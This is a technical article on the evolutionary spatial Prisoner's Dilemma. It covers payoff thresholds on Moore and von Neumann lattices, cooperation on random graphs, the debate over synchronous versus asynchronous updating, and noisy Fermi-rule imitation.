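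The upper limit means something different here than in the Moore case. When each player has four neighbours, a cooperator on a straight border scores 3 and the defector opposite scores only T, so cooperators still advance across straight borders when T is well above 3/2. According to Nowak, clusters can still expand horizontally and vertically when T is between 3/2 and 2, forming a network of straight strips that he compares to a railway.

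#### Five regimes for general payoffs

Most of these results rest on P = S = 0. Schweitzer, Behera and Mühlenbein (2002), in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*, worked out the four-neighbour case for general payoffs. They listed the configurations that can occur where cooperators and defectors meet, and asked when a cooperator with a given number of cooperating neighbours outscores a defector with one fewer. In total payoffs, this gives three inequalities:

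4R > 3T + P

3R + S > 2T + 2P

2R + 2S > T + 3P

The left-hand sides are the scores of cooperators with four, three and two cooperating neighbours, and the right-hand sides are the scores of defectors with three, two and one. There are five regimes, depending on which inequalities hold.

- **A.** All three hold. Cooperators form large, stable areas and end up as the majority.
- **B.** Only the first fails. Clusters of cooperators grow, split and disappear without end, and cooperators are a minority on average.
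- **C.** The first two fail, but a cooperator with three cooperating neighbours still outscores a defector with one, and a cooperator with four still outscores a defector with two. Cooperators survive in small clusters.
- **D.** The two strategies can coexist only if a perfectly straight border separates them. From a random start, defectors take over completely.
- **E.** T + 3P exceeds 4R, so even a defector with a single cooperating neighbour outscores every cooperator. Defectors take over from any start.

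With the Nowak–May payoffs, regime A runs from T = 1 to 4/3, B from 4/3 to 3/2 and C from 3/2 to 2. Regimes D and E do not occur. The analysis thus gives the same window of constant change that Nowak and May found by simulation.

The outcome also depends heavily on P. Schweitzer and colleagues fixed R = 3 and S = 0 and found that regime B narrows as P rises and vanishes at P = 0.75, a quarter of R. The classic payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 lie on the border between regimes C and D, and lead to a population of defectors from a random start. A defector earns P from each defecting neighbor, so defectors lose less by crowding together when P is higher.

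When P = 0, the label "small clusters" fits regime C poorly, and Nowak's railway network is a better description. The simulation that illustrates the regime used T = 4.5, R = 3 and P = 1, and in it a 3×3 block of cooperators grew to 13 and stopped. A corner cooperator earned 6, while the defectors beside it earned 7.5. With the Nowak–May payoffs (P = 0) at T = 1.7, a corner cooperator earns 2 and the defectors beside it earn 1.7, so the block advances along its full sides, growing to 21 cooperators and then 33.

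Schweitzer and colleagues also tried a game in which players take part in their neighbours' groups as well as their own, so each player plays 20 pairwise games per round instead of four. At payoffs from regime A, a block of nine cooperators spread to 95% of the grid, compared with 52% in the ordinary game. When the game began from a random mixture, cooperators were more likely to die out in the first few rounds.

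### Why published thresholds differ

The table lists the limits for the Nowak–May payoffs. The last column comes from the same comparisons as the others, with one point added to every cooperator's score.

| | Moore | Moore, self-interaction | Von Neumann | Von Neumann, self-interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lone defector spreads above | 1 | 9/8 | 1 | 5/4 |
| Defectors keep advancing above | 8/5 | 9/5 | 4/3 | 5/3 |
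| Cooperators retake ground below | 5/3 | 2 | 3/2 | 2 |
| Both advance for T between | 1.60 and 1.67 | 1.80 and 2 | 1.33 and 1.50 | 1.67 and 2 |
| Defectors cross straight borders above | 8/3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The third row refers to straight borders in the Moore columns and to the corners of defectors' blocks in the von Neumann columns.

Published thresholds differ partly because studies use different neighbourhoods and only some include self-interaction. In the table, 5/3 is both the point where cooperators stop advancing on a Moore lattice without self-interaction and the point where defectors start advancing on a von Neumann lattice with self-interaction.

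Authors also use "threshold" for different events. Segovia-Martin places the collapse of cooperation at 5/3, while Kolotev and colleagues call 9/5 the critical value. The first is the upper end of a window from 8/5 to 5/3, and the second is the lower end of a window from 9/5 to 2, so self-interaction doesn't explain the whole gap between them. Defectors begin to make lasting gains at the lower end of each window, where cooperators fall to about 30% of the grid. Cooperators stop making lasting gains at the upper end, where they nearly vanish.

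None of these limits carries over to models with a different updating rule. The upper end of every Moore window depends on cooperators advancing along straight lines, and Szabó and Tőke point out in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice* that cooperators no longer advance this way once players update at random.

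## What happens from random starting positions

Most simulations begin with cooperators and defectors scattered at random, which is a hard start for cooperators. If half of the players cooperate, a 3×3 square contains nine cooperators with probability 1/512. A grid of 10,000 players therefore begins with only about 20 such squares, and nearly all of them have other cooperators nearby that raise the scores of the defectors in between. Schweitzer and colleagues describe a typical run where each player has four neighbours. Cooperators first shrank to a few small islands, which then grew until cooperators were the majority. The outcome depends on how many clusters survive the first rounds and whether they can then grow.

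### A lattice that starts half and half

Segovia-Martin ran 1,000 simulations for each value of T on a 100 × 100 Moore lattice without self-interaction. Each run began with about half of the players cooperating and ended after 100 steps. He then repeated the experiment on a random graph, where each of 10,000 players has eight neighbours but the links follow no spatial pattern. The table gives the average share of cooperators at the end.

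| T | Moore lattice | Random graph |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 94.5% | 91.4% |
| 1.10 | 93.7% | 91.7% |
| 1.15 | 88.2% | 63.5% |
| 1.30 | 90.3% | 43.4% |
| 1.45 | 88.0% | 19.0% |
| 1.55 | 88.3% | 0.3% |
| 1.60 | 43.0% | 0.2% |
| 1.65 | 20.9% | 0.3% |
| 1.67 | 0.02% | 0.4% |
| 1.80 | 0.005% | 0.4% |
| 2.00 | 0.0008% | 0.03% |

On the lattice, cooperation falls in steps as T rises. As Kolotev and colleagues point out, a given starting grid goes through exactly the same sequence of patterns at every value of T between two neighbouring thresholds. Cooperation stays above 80% up to T = 1.55, then falls to 43%, 21% and almost nothing. This decline looks gradual because it includes T = 1.60, which falls exactly on a threshold. There 5T equals 8, so a defector at a corner ties with a cooperator surrounded by other cooperators, and the result depends on how the program breaks ties. Between 8/5 and 5/3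 there is only one level, so the results for T = 1.65 and T = 1.66 are identical. Above 5/3, the results for 1.67, 1.68 and 1.70 are also identical to each other. *On Evolutionary Spatial Heterogeneous Games* (2007) reports similar steps for four neighbours, at 4/3, 3/2 and 2.

Antonov, Burovski and Shchur (2021), in *Mean-field interactions in evolutionary spatial games*, tested what happens when scores can vary more finely. They gave each player a small bonus that depended on f, the current share of cooperators in the whole population. This changed the comparison of 8 with 5T to one of 8 + f with (5 + f)T, so the thresholds moved as f changed. The share of cooperators then varied continuously with T, instead of jumping at 3/2, 8/5 and 5/3 as it did without the bonus.

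Above T = 5/3, only full rectangles survive, and they are rare. At T = 1.67, Segovia-Martin's 1,000 runs left 226 rectangles, about three quarters of them 3×3 blocks. The number fell to 68 at T = 1.75, to 50 between 1.80 and 1.95, and to 8 at T = 2. An isolated block would survive at all of these values, but in the first few rounds a higher T makes it easier for defectors with several cooperating neighbours to destroy a block before the strays around it disappear.

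### What the 21% average hides

Antonov and colleagues ran a 400 × 400 lattice for 10,000 rounds and found a long-run cooperator share of about 30% when the benefit of defecting was between 8/5 and 5/3. Segovia-Martin's 21% is lower, either because some populations were still recovering after 100 steps or because cooperators had died out in some runs.

His own figures point to extinction. At T = 1.65 the average was 20.9%, but the standard deviation between runs was 14.0 percentage points, which is very large. Suppose that cooperators died out in some runs and reached a common level L in the remaining fraction p. The mean and standard deviation then require

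pL = 0.209 and L√(p(1 − p)) = 0.140

The solution is p ≈ 0.69 and L ≈ 0.30. This value of L almost exactly matches the long-run level of 30%, which the calculation does not assume. The number of clusters per run, with a mean of 64.6 and a standard deviation of 43.3, also gives p ≈ 0.69. Cooperators had probably vanished in about 310 of the 1,000 runs and had already reached their usual level in most of the others. This timing is plausible because the edges of an isolated block advance one cell per round, so a single block can span a grid 100 cells wide in about 50 rounds.

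This kind of extinction happens mostly because the grid is small. A 400 × 400 lattice has 16 times the area of a 100 × 100 one. If clusters survive independently in different parts of the larger lattice, the chance that none survives is about 0.31¹⁶, or less than one in 100 million.

Even the 30% level does not last forever on a finite grid. Wu, Fu and Wang (2022) proved in *Evolutionary games and spatial periodicity* that every run must end in a fixed pattern or a repeating cycle, except perhaps at isolated payoffs where scores tie. They measured how long this takes with self-interaction at T = 1.951. A 20 × 20 grid took hundreds or thousands of rounds, a 30 × 30 grid usually took millions, and a 40 × 40 grid had not visibly settled after 100 million. A 99 × 99 grid that began with one defector entered its cycle after just over a billion rounds, with only 16 rotating clusters of six cooperators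 each, about 1% of the population.

Wu and colleagues report similarly slow settling without self-interaction when T is between 8/5 and 5/3. The 30% figure therefore applies to a phase that lasts longer than any practical simulation of a large grid, but the final share on a small grid can be very different.

### The same game on a random graph

On the random graph, cooperation begins to fall just above T = 1.1. Each player has the same number of neighbours as on the lattice, so the difference must come from how those neighbours connect to each other. On a Moore lattice, 12 of the 28 possible pairs among a player's eight neighbours are connected to each other, while almost none are in a large random graph.

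When a single defector spreads on the lattice, each of its first eight copies borders some of the others, so none has more than five cooperating neighbours. On the graph, the eight new defectors have no links to each other, so each still has seven cooperating neighbours and scores 7T. Once T exceeds 8/7, or about 1.14, they outscore every cooperator and convert their neighbours, who then also have seven cooperating neighbours each. Crowding stops defectors on the lattice until T reaches 8/5, but it hardly slows them on the graph until they meet other defectors. The threshold of 1.14 fits the drop in cooperation from 92% at T = 1.10 to 64% at T = 1.15.

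At high T, most surviving clusters on the graph are completed stars. A completed star is a cooperator, called the hub, with eight cooperating neighbours, called leaves. The hub scores 8 and each leaf scores 1. A defector next to a leaf scores T, so the leaves keep copying the hub as long as T is below 8, but the defector never copies the leaf because T is more than 1.

The star is the graph's counterpart of the 3×3 block. Both contain nine players, including a fully surrounded cooperator that protects the other eight. Players on the side of a block also support each other and score 5, which lets the block grow when T is below 5/3. Each leaf of a star has only the hub as a cooperating neighbor, so an isolated star cannot grow at any T above 1.

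From about T = 1.65 to 1.95, a typical graph held two or three stable clusters. At least about 80% of these were either single stars or pairs of linked hubs with 14 leaves. Random graphs therefore kept more cooperators than the lattice when T was above 5/3, although both kept very few.

Segovia-Martin attributes the earlier decline to stars that fail to complete. A hub with m cooperating neighbours converts a missing leaf if m > qT, where q is the number of cooperators next to that leaf, including the hub. The inequality holds when no other high scorer is nearby, but he overstates its effect. He writes that from T = 1.6 a single stray cooperator next to the leaf can defeat a hub with five cooperating neighbours. With one stray, q is 2 and the defector scores 3.2, which is less than the hub's 5. The defector would need three strays to beat the hub, with a score of 6.4. Incomplete stars may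 explain part of the decline, but how easily defectors spread from neighbour to neighbour better explains why it starts so early.

*Promotion of cooperation on networks?* (2009) cites a similar finding for a wider set of games: compared with random networks with the same number of neighbours, lattices significantly affect cooperation only when many of a player's neighbours are also each other's neighbours.

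### Is the collapse kinetic?

Segovia-Martin calls the lattice's collapse near 5/3 "kinetic rather than critical". By "kinetic" he means that rectangles can still grow just below the threshold, but other shapes gradually stop growing or break up, leaving too few growing clusters to fill the grid in the available time. A critical transition would be a collective change in which fluctuations become larger and slower as T approaches the threshold.

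His account is right that irregular clusters fail before rectangles do, and that above 5/3 the number of survivors depends on the first few rounds. But it fits the two large drops in cooperation poorly. The first, from 88% to 21%, happens at T = 8/5, where defectors begin to advance from their corners. The second, by a factor of about 950, happens between T = 1.66 and T = 1.67, and rectangles lose their ability to grow at exactly 5/3. Nothing changes gradually between 8/5 and 5/3. A shortage of time is also an unlikely cause if the surviving populations had already reached 30%.

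The claim that the collapse is not critical has better support. Kolotev and colleagues conclude that the jumps do not match any transition known from statistical physics. Near an ordinary critical point, a system's behaviour depends on its distance from that point. Here the distance has no effect, since a population at T = 1.61 behaves exactly like one at T = 1.66. In effect, the rules change at T = 5/3, because one comparison between neighbours starts to favour the other side. Genuine phase transitions appear in models where players sometimes copy a worse strategy.

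### When the starting share matters

When the benefit of defecting is between 8/5 and 5/3, clusters of cooperators keep forming and breaking up, and the starting share of cooperators has little effect on their long-run share as long as some survive. Above 5/3, the surviving clusters stop changing within a few rounds, and the long-run share depends heavily on the starting share.

Antonov and colleagues began most of their runs with 90% cooperators. Their figures imply that frozen squares then hold about 23% of the population just above 5/3, roughly a thousand times the share that Segovia-Martin found when starting with 50%. The gap is less surprising given that 39% of all players start at the centre of a 3×3 square of cooperators when 90% cooperate, compared with only 0.2% when 50% do.

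Antonov and colleagues nevertheless state that the starting share of cooperators makes no difference once they exclude runs in which every cooperator starts isolated and disappears at once. This cannot be true when T is above 5/3. The few grids on which Segovia-Martin found surviving cooperators mostly held a single block of them, about 0.1% of the players. Hauert's runs from 20% and 80% cooperators also ended very differently at these values of T.

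*Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* (2008) reports that the starting share of cooperators doesn't matter under the imitate-the-best rule. But it compares the point at which populations switch between full cooperation and full defection, whereas frozen blocks leave a population between these extremes.

Schweitzer and colleagues found the same division with four neighbours. They started from 50%, 75% and 90% cooperators on a 40 × 40 grid. The starting share hardly affected the long-run average where cooperators formed large areas or where the pattern kept changing, but it did affect the number of clusters where cooperators survived only in small static ones.

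#### Cooperation percolation

Yang, Rong and Wang (2014), in *Cooperation percolation in spatial prisoner's dilemma game*, looked for the smallest starting share of cooperators at which a population ends up with one giant cluster of them. They used percolation theory, which studies when scattered cells join into a connected cluster that takes up a fixed share of the grid, however large the grid is. Their model used a lattice with four neighbours and the imitate-the-best rule, but players revised their strategies one at a time. They located the threshold by comparing grids of up to 1600 × 1600 players.

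| T | Starting share needed for a giant cluster |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4/3 | 75.5% |
| 4/3 to 3/2 | 100% |
| 3/2 to 2 | 95.5% |
| Above 2 | 100% |

The requirement is stricter when T is between 4/3 and 3/2, where even one defector is enough to prevent a giant cluster, than when T is between 3/2 and 2, where a few defectors are harmless. The behaviour of a 3×3 block of defectors may explain this. Below 3/2, each corner defector scores less than the cooperators beside it, so the corners switch to cooperation and leave a cross whose four arms each have three cooperating neighbours. If T is also above 4/3, these arms outscore every cooperator and defection spreads again. When T is between 3/2 and 2, the corners remain defectors, so no new arms form and the block does not change.

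The threshold is 100% in both ranges, but for different reasons. Above T = 2, a single defector wipes out the cooperators. Between T = 4/3 and T = 3/2, many cooperators survive, but a network of defectors divides them into small clusters. Cooperation can therefore persist without a giant cluster.

### Small disturbances and chaos

The constantly changing patterns are often called chaotic, which means that a tiny difference at the start eventually alters the whole pattern. Alfaro and Sanjuán (2023) tested this in *Hamming distance as a measure of spatial chaos in evolutionary games*. They ran two copies of a grid, identical except for one player, and counted the cells that later differed between them, a count known as the Hamming distance.

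With self-interaction and T between 9/5 and 2, the distance grew until the copies differed as much as two unrelated grids with the same share of cooperators. If that share is 32%, unrelated grids differ in 2 × 0.32 × 0.68, or about 44%, of their cells. On a grid 100 cells wide, the distance reached most of this value in about 56 rounds. At other values of T, it stayed at or near zero. The share of cooperators was the same in both copies, so the chaos affects only which players cooperate.

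Alfaro and Sanjuán also dispute Nowak and May's description of these patterns as fractals. On a 999 × 999 grid, the clusters were all of similar size and did not repeat at larger scales.

Aydogmus asked in July 2026 which payoffs produce chaos, using four neighbours and letting S vary as well as T. He measured two things:

- **Early growth.** He changed a few players in a random starting grid, ran the original and the altered copy for one round, and compared the number of differing cells before and after. The average ratio for very small changes is called the Derrida slope. A slope above 1 means that small differences grow.
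- **Long-run persistence.** He let both copies run on and measured the share of cells on which they still differed. If this stays above zero, the copies never become the same.

Together, the two measures give four cases.

| | Copies become the same | Copies stay different |
|---|---|---|
| Slope below 1 | Ordered | Subcritical chaos |
| Slope above 1 | Transient chaos | Sustained chaos |

He derived the boundaries from ties between neighbouring players. With n cooperating neighbours, a cooperator scores n + (4 − n)S and a defector scores nT. Three ties enclosed the region where differences persisted, whether 20%, 50% or 80% of players cooperated at the start:

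4 = 3T

3 + S = 2T

1 + 3S = T

In the first tie, a cooperator with four cooperating neighbours scores the same as a defector with three. In the second, a cooperator with three cooperating neighbours scores the same as a defector with two. With S = 0, these ties occur at T = 4/3 and T = 3/2, the ends of the known window for the von Neumann neighbourhood. The third tie is between a cooperator and a defector that each have one cooperating neighbour, and it sets the boundary only when T is above 1.6.

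Schweitzer and colleagues had already used the first two of these ties in 2002 to bound the regime of constant change, so Aydogmus goes too far in presenting them all as newly identified boundaries of chaos. Aydogmus does add direct measurements of sensitivity and an extension to other values of S, which includes the Snowdrift game. The theory behind the boundaries is exact only when every player starts with the same strategy. For random starts, he argues informally that chaos begins when the first common type of local pattern becomes unstable.

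The starting share does change the early growth of a disturbance. When 20% of players cooperate at the start and S = 0, the whole window from T = 4/3 to 3/2 counts as subcritical chaos: small differences shrink in the first round but persist in the long run. Aydogmus compares this to turbulence in a liquid, where a smooth flow can absorb small disturbances but not large ones. A simpler explanation may be that the slope covers only the first round, when most of the scattered cooperators are about to defect anyway, so changing one player often makes no difference. The clusters whose borders amplify small differences form only later.

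## Updating players one at a time

In Nowak and May's model, every player revises its strategy at the same moment. In 1993, Huberman and Glance argued in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* that the model's results depend on this. In most social settings, people act at different times and on information that may be imperfect or out of date, although seasons can synchronise breeding in some organisms. Huberman and Glance therefore wanted simulations in which at most one player changes strategy at a time.

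### Huberman and Glance's experiment

They repeated one of Nowak and May's runs on a 99 × 99 grid with fixed edges and self-interaction. The run started with a single defector at the centre and cooperators everywhere else. With synchronous updating, they got the same symmetrical pattern as Nowak and May, and they show it after 217 rounds. They do not state T, but this kind of pattern appears only when T is between 9/5 and 2.

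Huberman and Glance then ran the same game asynchronously. One randomly chosen player at a time copied the highest scorer in its neighbourhood, and scores were updated as soon as any player changed strategy. Each player still got one turn per generation on average. Everyone was defecting within about a hundred generations. Huberman and Glance reported the same outcome whenever the starting grid contained at least one defector. They concluded that the results cast doubt on both the idea that territory favours cooperation and the constant long-run share of cooperators.

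### Why the order matters

Updating players one at a time does not change frozen patterns, because no player in them would switch strategy, whatever the order. When the benefit of defecting is between 9/5 and 2, however, cooperators rely on advancing along straight borders to make up for their losses at corners.

Take a straight border at T = 1.85, with self-interaction. The cooperators along it score 6 and the defectors opposite score 5.55. If everyone updates together, the whole front row of defectors switches at once and the new border is as straight as the old one. If players update one at a time, a single defector switches first. These are the scores around it just afterwards, with cooperators in bold:

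| | | | | |
|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 0 | T | T | T | 0 |
| 3T | 4T | **4** | 4T | 3T |
| **6** | **7** | **7** | **7** | **6** |
| **9** | **9** | **9** | **9** | **9** |

The defectors on either side of the new cooperator score 4T, or 7.4, and the best cooperator they touch scores 7, so they keep defecting. The new cooperator touches these defectors too, so it goes back to defecting at its next turn unless something nearby changes first. These bumps keep forming along the border, but the border does not move forward.

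Defectors can spread even when players update one at a time. A defector at the corner of a square block of defectors scores 5T, or 9.25, which is more than any cooperator can score. Whichever neighbour it converts first has at least five cooperating neighbours, so the new defector also scores at least 9.25 and can convert others.

Cooperators can still take back a row of defectors from its ends. If the row sits on top of a wider block of defectors, the defector at each end has four cooperating neighbours and scores 7.4. It switches because it touches a cooperator that scores 8. But the last defector left in the row has five cooperating neighbours and scores 9.25, so defection starts to spread again.

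Judging by the same scores, cooperation should survive at lower T. Below 9/5, a corner defector can no longer beat a cooperator that scores 9. Below 7/4, 4T is less than 7, so a lone new cooperator on a straight border keeps cooperating and its neighbours start to cooperate too. Cooperation spreads less evenly than under synchronous updating. Where two new stretches of cooperators meet, the last defector between them scores 5T against 8, so it can keep defecting as long as T is above 8/5. Without self-interaction, the three limits are 8/5, 3/2 and 7/5, respectively.

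#### Delayed information

Huberman and Glance also tried asynchronous updating in which players compared old scores instead of current ones. The longer the delay, the more cooperation there was in the end. With delays of several generations, the population also took longer to settle.

They don't explain why, but the straight border suggests a reason. After the first defector switches, its neighbours still compare the old scores of 6 and 5.55, so they switch as well. The delay thus lets nearby players act on the same state of the grid, much as synchronous updating does.

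This finding weakens their broader argument. They described real players as acting on delayed information, but the players in their main asynchronous experiment act on current scores. If delays are common in nature, cooperators may do better there than they did in that experiment.

### The reply

Martin Nowak, Sebastian Bonhoeffer and Robert May replied in 1994 with *Spatial games and the maintenance of cooperation*. As Nowak and Sigmund later summarised the work, it varied the timing of updates and also how strictly players copied the best scorer. If A is a player's score, each neighbour takes over a cell with a probability proportional to A raised to the power m. The chance that the cell goes to a cooperator is therefore

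(sum of Aᵐ over cooperating neighbours) / (sum of Aᵐ over all neighbours)

When m = 0, every neighbour has the same chance of taking over, whatever its score. When m = 1, a neighbour who scores 6 is twice as likely to take over as one who scores 3. When m = 10, it is about a thousand times as likely, and as m grows without limit, the rule approaches imitate-the-best.

The simulations covered T from 1 to 2 and the full range of m, with both synchronous and asynchronous updating. In the case Huberman and Glance studied, with high T and the imitate-the-best rule, the simulations confirmed that cooperators and defectors coexist only if all players update together. But cooperators persisted under asynchronous updating in a substantial part of the range. At m = 1, asynchronous updating allowed coexistence at more values of T than synchronous updating did.

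At m = 1, cooperators survived in only a small range of T under either kind of timing, so the result there is only weak support for cooperation. Nowak and Sigmund explain that a cooperator in a good cluster cannot easily pass on its advantage when copying depends so loosely on score. Cooperators did much better in a version where a cell could stay empty if the players around it had low scores. Defectors then tended to ruin their own surroundings, and cooperators moved into the empty cells. Cooperators survived this way at m = 1 even when T was very large.

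A companion paper from the same year, *More Spatial Games*, reports that a strategy can steadily die out while earning the higher average payoff. Nowak and Sigmund attribute this to the borders between cooperators and defectors. Most cooperators may be scoring well inside clusters while most defectors earn nothing from each other, but only the players at the borders affect which strategy takes the next cell. The few defectors there can outscore the cooperators beside them.

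### How much synchrony is needed

The argument resumed in *Nature* in 1996, when Arijit Mukherji, Vijay Rajan and James Slagle questioned whether cooperation on a grid was robust. According to *Robustness and fragility* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm, 2024), Mukherji and colleagues found that cooperation in the original high-T game disappears when as few as about 15% of players update out of step with the rest, and that it also suffers when players sometimes choose a strategy at random.

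Izquierdo and colleagues reran the game at T = 1.85 on an 81 × 81 grid, starting with 90% cooperators, and changed one assumption at a time.

| Change to the original model | Long-run cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | about 32% |
| 4% of revisions are random | about 15% |
| 5% of revisions are random | about 3%, nearly all of it from the random choices |
| One player updates at a time | none |
| No self-interaction | none, apart from small clusters left from the start |
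| P = 0.1 instead of 0 | none, apart from small clusters left from the start |

Their asynchronous version differs slightly from Huberman and Glance's because every player revises exactly once per round, in random order, but the outcome is the same. The small clusters in the last two rows also disappear once a little randomness is added.

In *Prisoner's Dilemma with Semi-synchronous Updates* (2009), a fixed fraction of the players on a lattice updated at each step, a scheme between updating everyone at once and updating one player at a time. The paper presents evidence for a first-order transition, meaning a sudden jump from one state to another, rather than a gradual decline in cooperation as players fall out of step.

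*Robustness of cooperation* (Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May, 1996) replied to Mukherji and his colleagues in the same issue. Izquierdo and colleagues cite this reply and the two 1994 papers for the point that cooperation is much more robust when T is lower. They tested this at T = 1.3 with all the unfavourable changes at once: 5% random choices, no self-interaction, P = 0.1 and one player updating at a time. When 25% of players cooperated at the start, more than half cooperated in the long run.

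The scores at a straight border fit this result. At T = 1.3 and P = 0.1, the defectors beside a lone new cooperator score 5.6, while the cooperators behind it score 6. The new cooperator therefore keeps cooperating, and the defectors beside it switch to cooperation.

The two sides were mostly right about different values of T. Huberman and Glance showed that the kaleidoscopes and the steady 32% share need synchronous updating, and Mukherji and his co-authors showed that the synchrony has to be nearly complete. Both results come from the range of T in which cooperators depend most on updating together, so neither justifies a general doubt about network reciprocity. Nowak and his co-authors showed that cooperation survives asynchronous updating at lower T, but not that the patterns that had made the model famous also survive it.

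Most broader surveys have found that update timing matters only for some parameter values. Hauert compared synchronous and asynchronous updating over a wide range of T and S and found surprisingly little difference. Asynchronous updating smoothed out abrupt changes and tended to lower cooperation, but the overall pattern was the same. However, his survey could hardly have detected Huberman and Glance's effect, because he varied T in steps of 0.2, which almost skipped the range where the lattice keeps changing.

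The review *Evolutionary game theory* (2009) describes later work that limits the effect to particular versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma or to players with short memories. The same review reports that asynchronous updating can raise or lower cooperation in the Snowdrift game.

### Mathematical results

Almost all of this evidence comes from simulations. Proofs are harder because the same starting grid can develop in a huge number of ways when players update in random order.

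Foxall and Lanchier (2016), in *Evolutionary games on the lattice*, studied players who revise at random times and always copy their best-scoring neighbour. Their theorems for grids do not cover the Prisoner's Dilemma. For that game they turned to a single row of players with two neighbours each, and found mixed patterns of cooperators and defectors that can never change if

2R > T + P > R + S

With the Nowak–May payoffs, this holds whenever T is between 1 and 2. Random timing alone therefore does not rule out coexistence, at least in one dimension.

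Duffy and Janssen (2016), in *The Spread of Cooperative Strategies on Grids with Random Asynchronous Updating*, proved that cooperators survive on a square grid when players have four neighbours and do not play against themselves, and T is between 1 and 4/3. In each round of their model, all players who would like to switch take turns in random order, and each checks the current scores before deciding.

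The proof starts with a lone defector among cooperators. The defector scores 4T, more than any cooperator, so one of its neighbours switches to defecting. Each of the two defectors now has only three cooperating neighbours and scores 3T, which is less than 4. Every cooperator beside the pair has a cooperating neighbour that scores 4, so no other cooperator ever switches.

Duffy and Janssen also show that no lone defectors exist after the first round. From then on, every defector scores less than 4, so a cooperator with four cooperating neighbours never switches to defecting, and neither do those neighbours. If each player starts as a cooperator with probability p, the chance that a given player and all twelve others within two steps of it cooperate is p¹³. On a very large grid, the share of cooperators therefore almost certainly stays above p¹³.

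This guarantee is about 25% when p = 0.9, but only about 0.01% when p = 0.5. Duffy and Janssen found in simulations that the true share is much higher. They also worked out the final share more exactly for very high and very low p:

- **Almost everyone cooperates at first.** Nearly every defector starts alone and converts exactly one neighbour, so the final share of cooperators is about 2p − 1. At p = 0.95, this gives 90%.
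- **Almost everyone defects at first.** Single cooperators and pairs disappear. Three in a straight line always grow into a stable cross of five, while three in an L shape do so half of the time and otherwise die out. Three cells can form a line in two orientations and an L in four, so the final share is about 5 × (2 + 4 × ½) × p³, or 20p³.

In the second case, the same L-shaped cluster may grow or vanish depending on who revises first, so the outcome of asynchronous updating can depend heavily on chance. The theorem covers only the values of T that threaten cooperation least. With four neighbours, defectors cannot keep advancing below T = 4/3 even when everyone updates together, so the proof does not cover the range in which Huberman and Glance saw cooperation collapse.

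## Imitation with mistakes

In most of the models so far, players never misjudge a score, whether they update together or one at a time. In 1998, Szabó and Tőke studied players on a square lattice who sometimes copy a neighbour with a lower score. These mistakes break up the frozen blocks of cooperators, and cooperators die out completely once the temptation to defect reaches a sharply defined value.

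### The Fermi rule

One randomly chosen player x picks one of its neighbours, y, at random. If their scores are U_x and U_y, then x copies y's strategy with probability

W = 1 / (1 + exp[(U_x − U_y)/K])

This is the Fermi rule, named after a function in physics with the same form. K is the noise, which corresponds to temperature in the physics function. Hauert and Szabó (2005), in *Game theory and physics*, interpret this noise as variation in payoffs or mistakes in decision making.

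Suppose a defector scores 2.5 and a neighbouring cooperator scores 3. The chance that one copies the other depends on which of them is choosing and on K.

| | K = 0.1 | K = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The defector picks the cooperator and copies it | 99.3% | 73.1% |
| The cooperator picks the defector and copies it | 0.7% | 26.9% |

As K approaches zero, a player always copies a neighbour with a higher score and never one with a lower score. As K grows without limit, the probability of copying approaches 50% in both cases.

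Doubling every payoff changes nothing under the imitate-the-best rule, but under the Fermi rule it has the same effect as halving K. Values of K are therefore comparable only between models that use the same payoff scale, which is set here by R = 1.

Even without noise, the Fermi rule differs from imitate-the-best because a player compares itself with one random neighbour instead of the best one. The centre of a 3×3 block therefore no longer protects the cooperators around it. At T = 1.7 and K = 0.1, a side cooperator that picks the defector opposite it has a 73% chance of becoming a defector.

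Under this rule, players who make a mistake still copy someone. They never pick a strategy at random, as players sometimes did in the experiments by Izquierdo and colleagues, so cooperation cannot return once the last cooperator has gone. Physicists call a state that the population cannot leave "absorbing", and this game has two, all cooperators and all defectors. Every finite population eventually reaches one of them, but on a large lattice a mixture can last far longer than any simulation. The critical temptation, the value of T above which cooperators die out, therefore refers to a very large population.

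Noise by itself does not help cooperators. Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki (2005), in *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices*, give the equation for a well-mixed population under the Fermi rule, where ρ is the share of cooperators:

dρ/dt = −ρ(1 − ρ) tanh[(U_D − U_C)/2K]

Defectors always earn more in a well-mixed population, so the right-hand side is negative at every K. Noise changes only how fast cooperators disappear.

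### Two extinction thresholds

Szabó and Tőke simulated lattices 200 to 1,000 cells wide, with Nowak and May's payoffs and self-interaction. With four neighbours, cooperators died out above T = 1.8472 at K = 0.1 and above T = 1.6644 at K = 0.5. Below these values, the long-run share of cooperators did not depend on the starting pattern. At K = 0.1, this share still fell in fairly steep steps near T = 4/3 and T = 3/2, where comparisons between neighbours change in the deterministic model. The steps became sharper as K decreased.

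At K = 0.5 there was also a lower threshold, T = 1.2687, below which defectors died out, even though a lone defector among cooperators has the highest score on the lattice.

As in Duffy and Janssen's model, one neighbour soon copies the lone defector, and each of the two then scores only 3T. Here self-interaction raises the score of the cooperators beside them to 4, so one of the two defectors soon switches back if T is below 4/3. The remaining defector may be the new one, in which case the defector has in effect moved by one cell. Repeated moves like this make small gangs of defectors wander at random over the lattice, whereas in the deterministic model they stay where they are forever. When two gangs meet they can merge, and a mistake can split a gang or eliminate it. If gangs disappear faster than they split, cooperators take over.

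With eight neighbours, again with self-interaction, the upper threshold was below 1.4 at K = 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5. In Nowak and May's version of the same game, cooperators hold about a third of the lattice up to T = 2. Mistakes are very rare at K = 0.02, so they can explain only part of this drop. Most of it must come from the other two changes: players update one at a time, which stops cooperators from advancing along straight borders, and each player compares scores with a single random neighbour.

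### Why this is a phase transition

Cooperation on the deterministic lattice collapses near 5/3 because one comparison between neighbours changes sign there. No comparison changes sign at 1.8472, because with four neighbours and self-interaction, a cooperator and a defector tie at ratios such as 5/3 and 2 but at none in between. The critical temptation also changes with K, while the ties do not, so the threshold is a property of the whole population.

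Near the threshold, the remaining cooperators live in small, scattered colonies. Szabó and Tőke describe how the colonies constantly move and change size and shape. A colony can split in two, merge with another or vanish. Cooperators survive as long as colonies split often enough to replace the ones that vanish.

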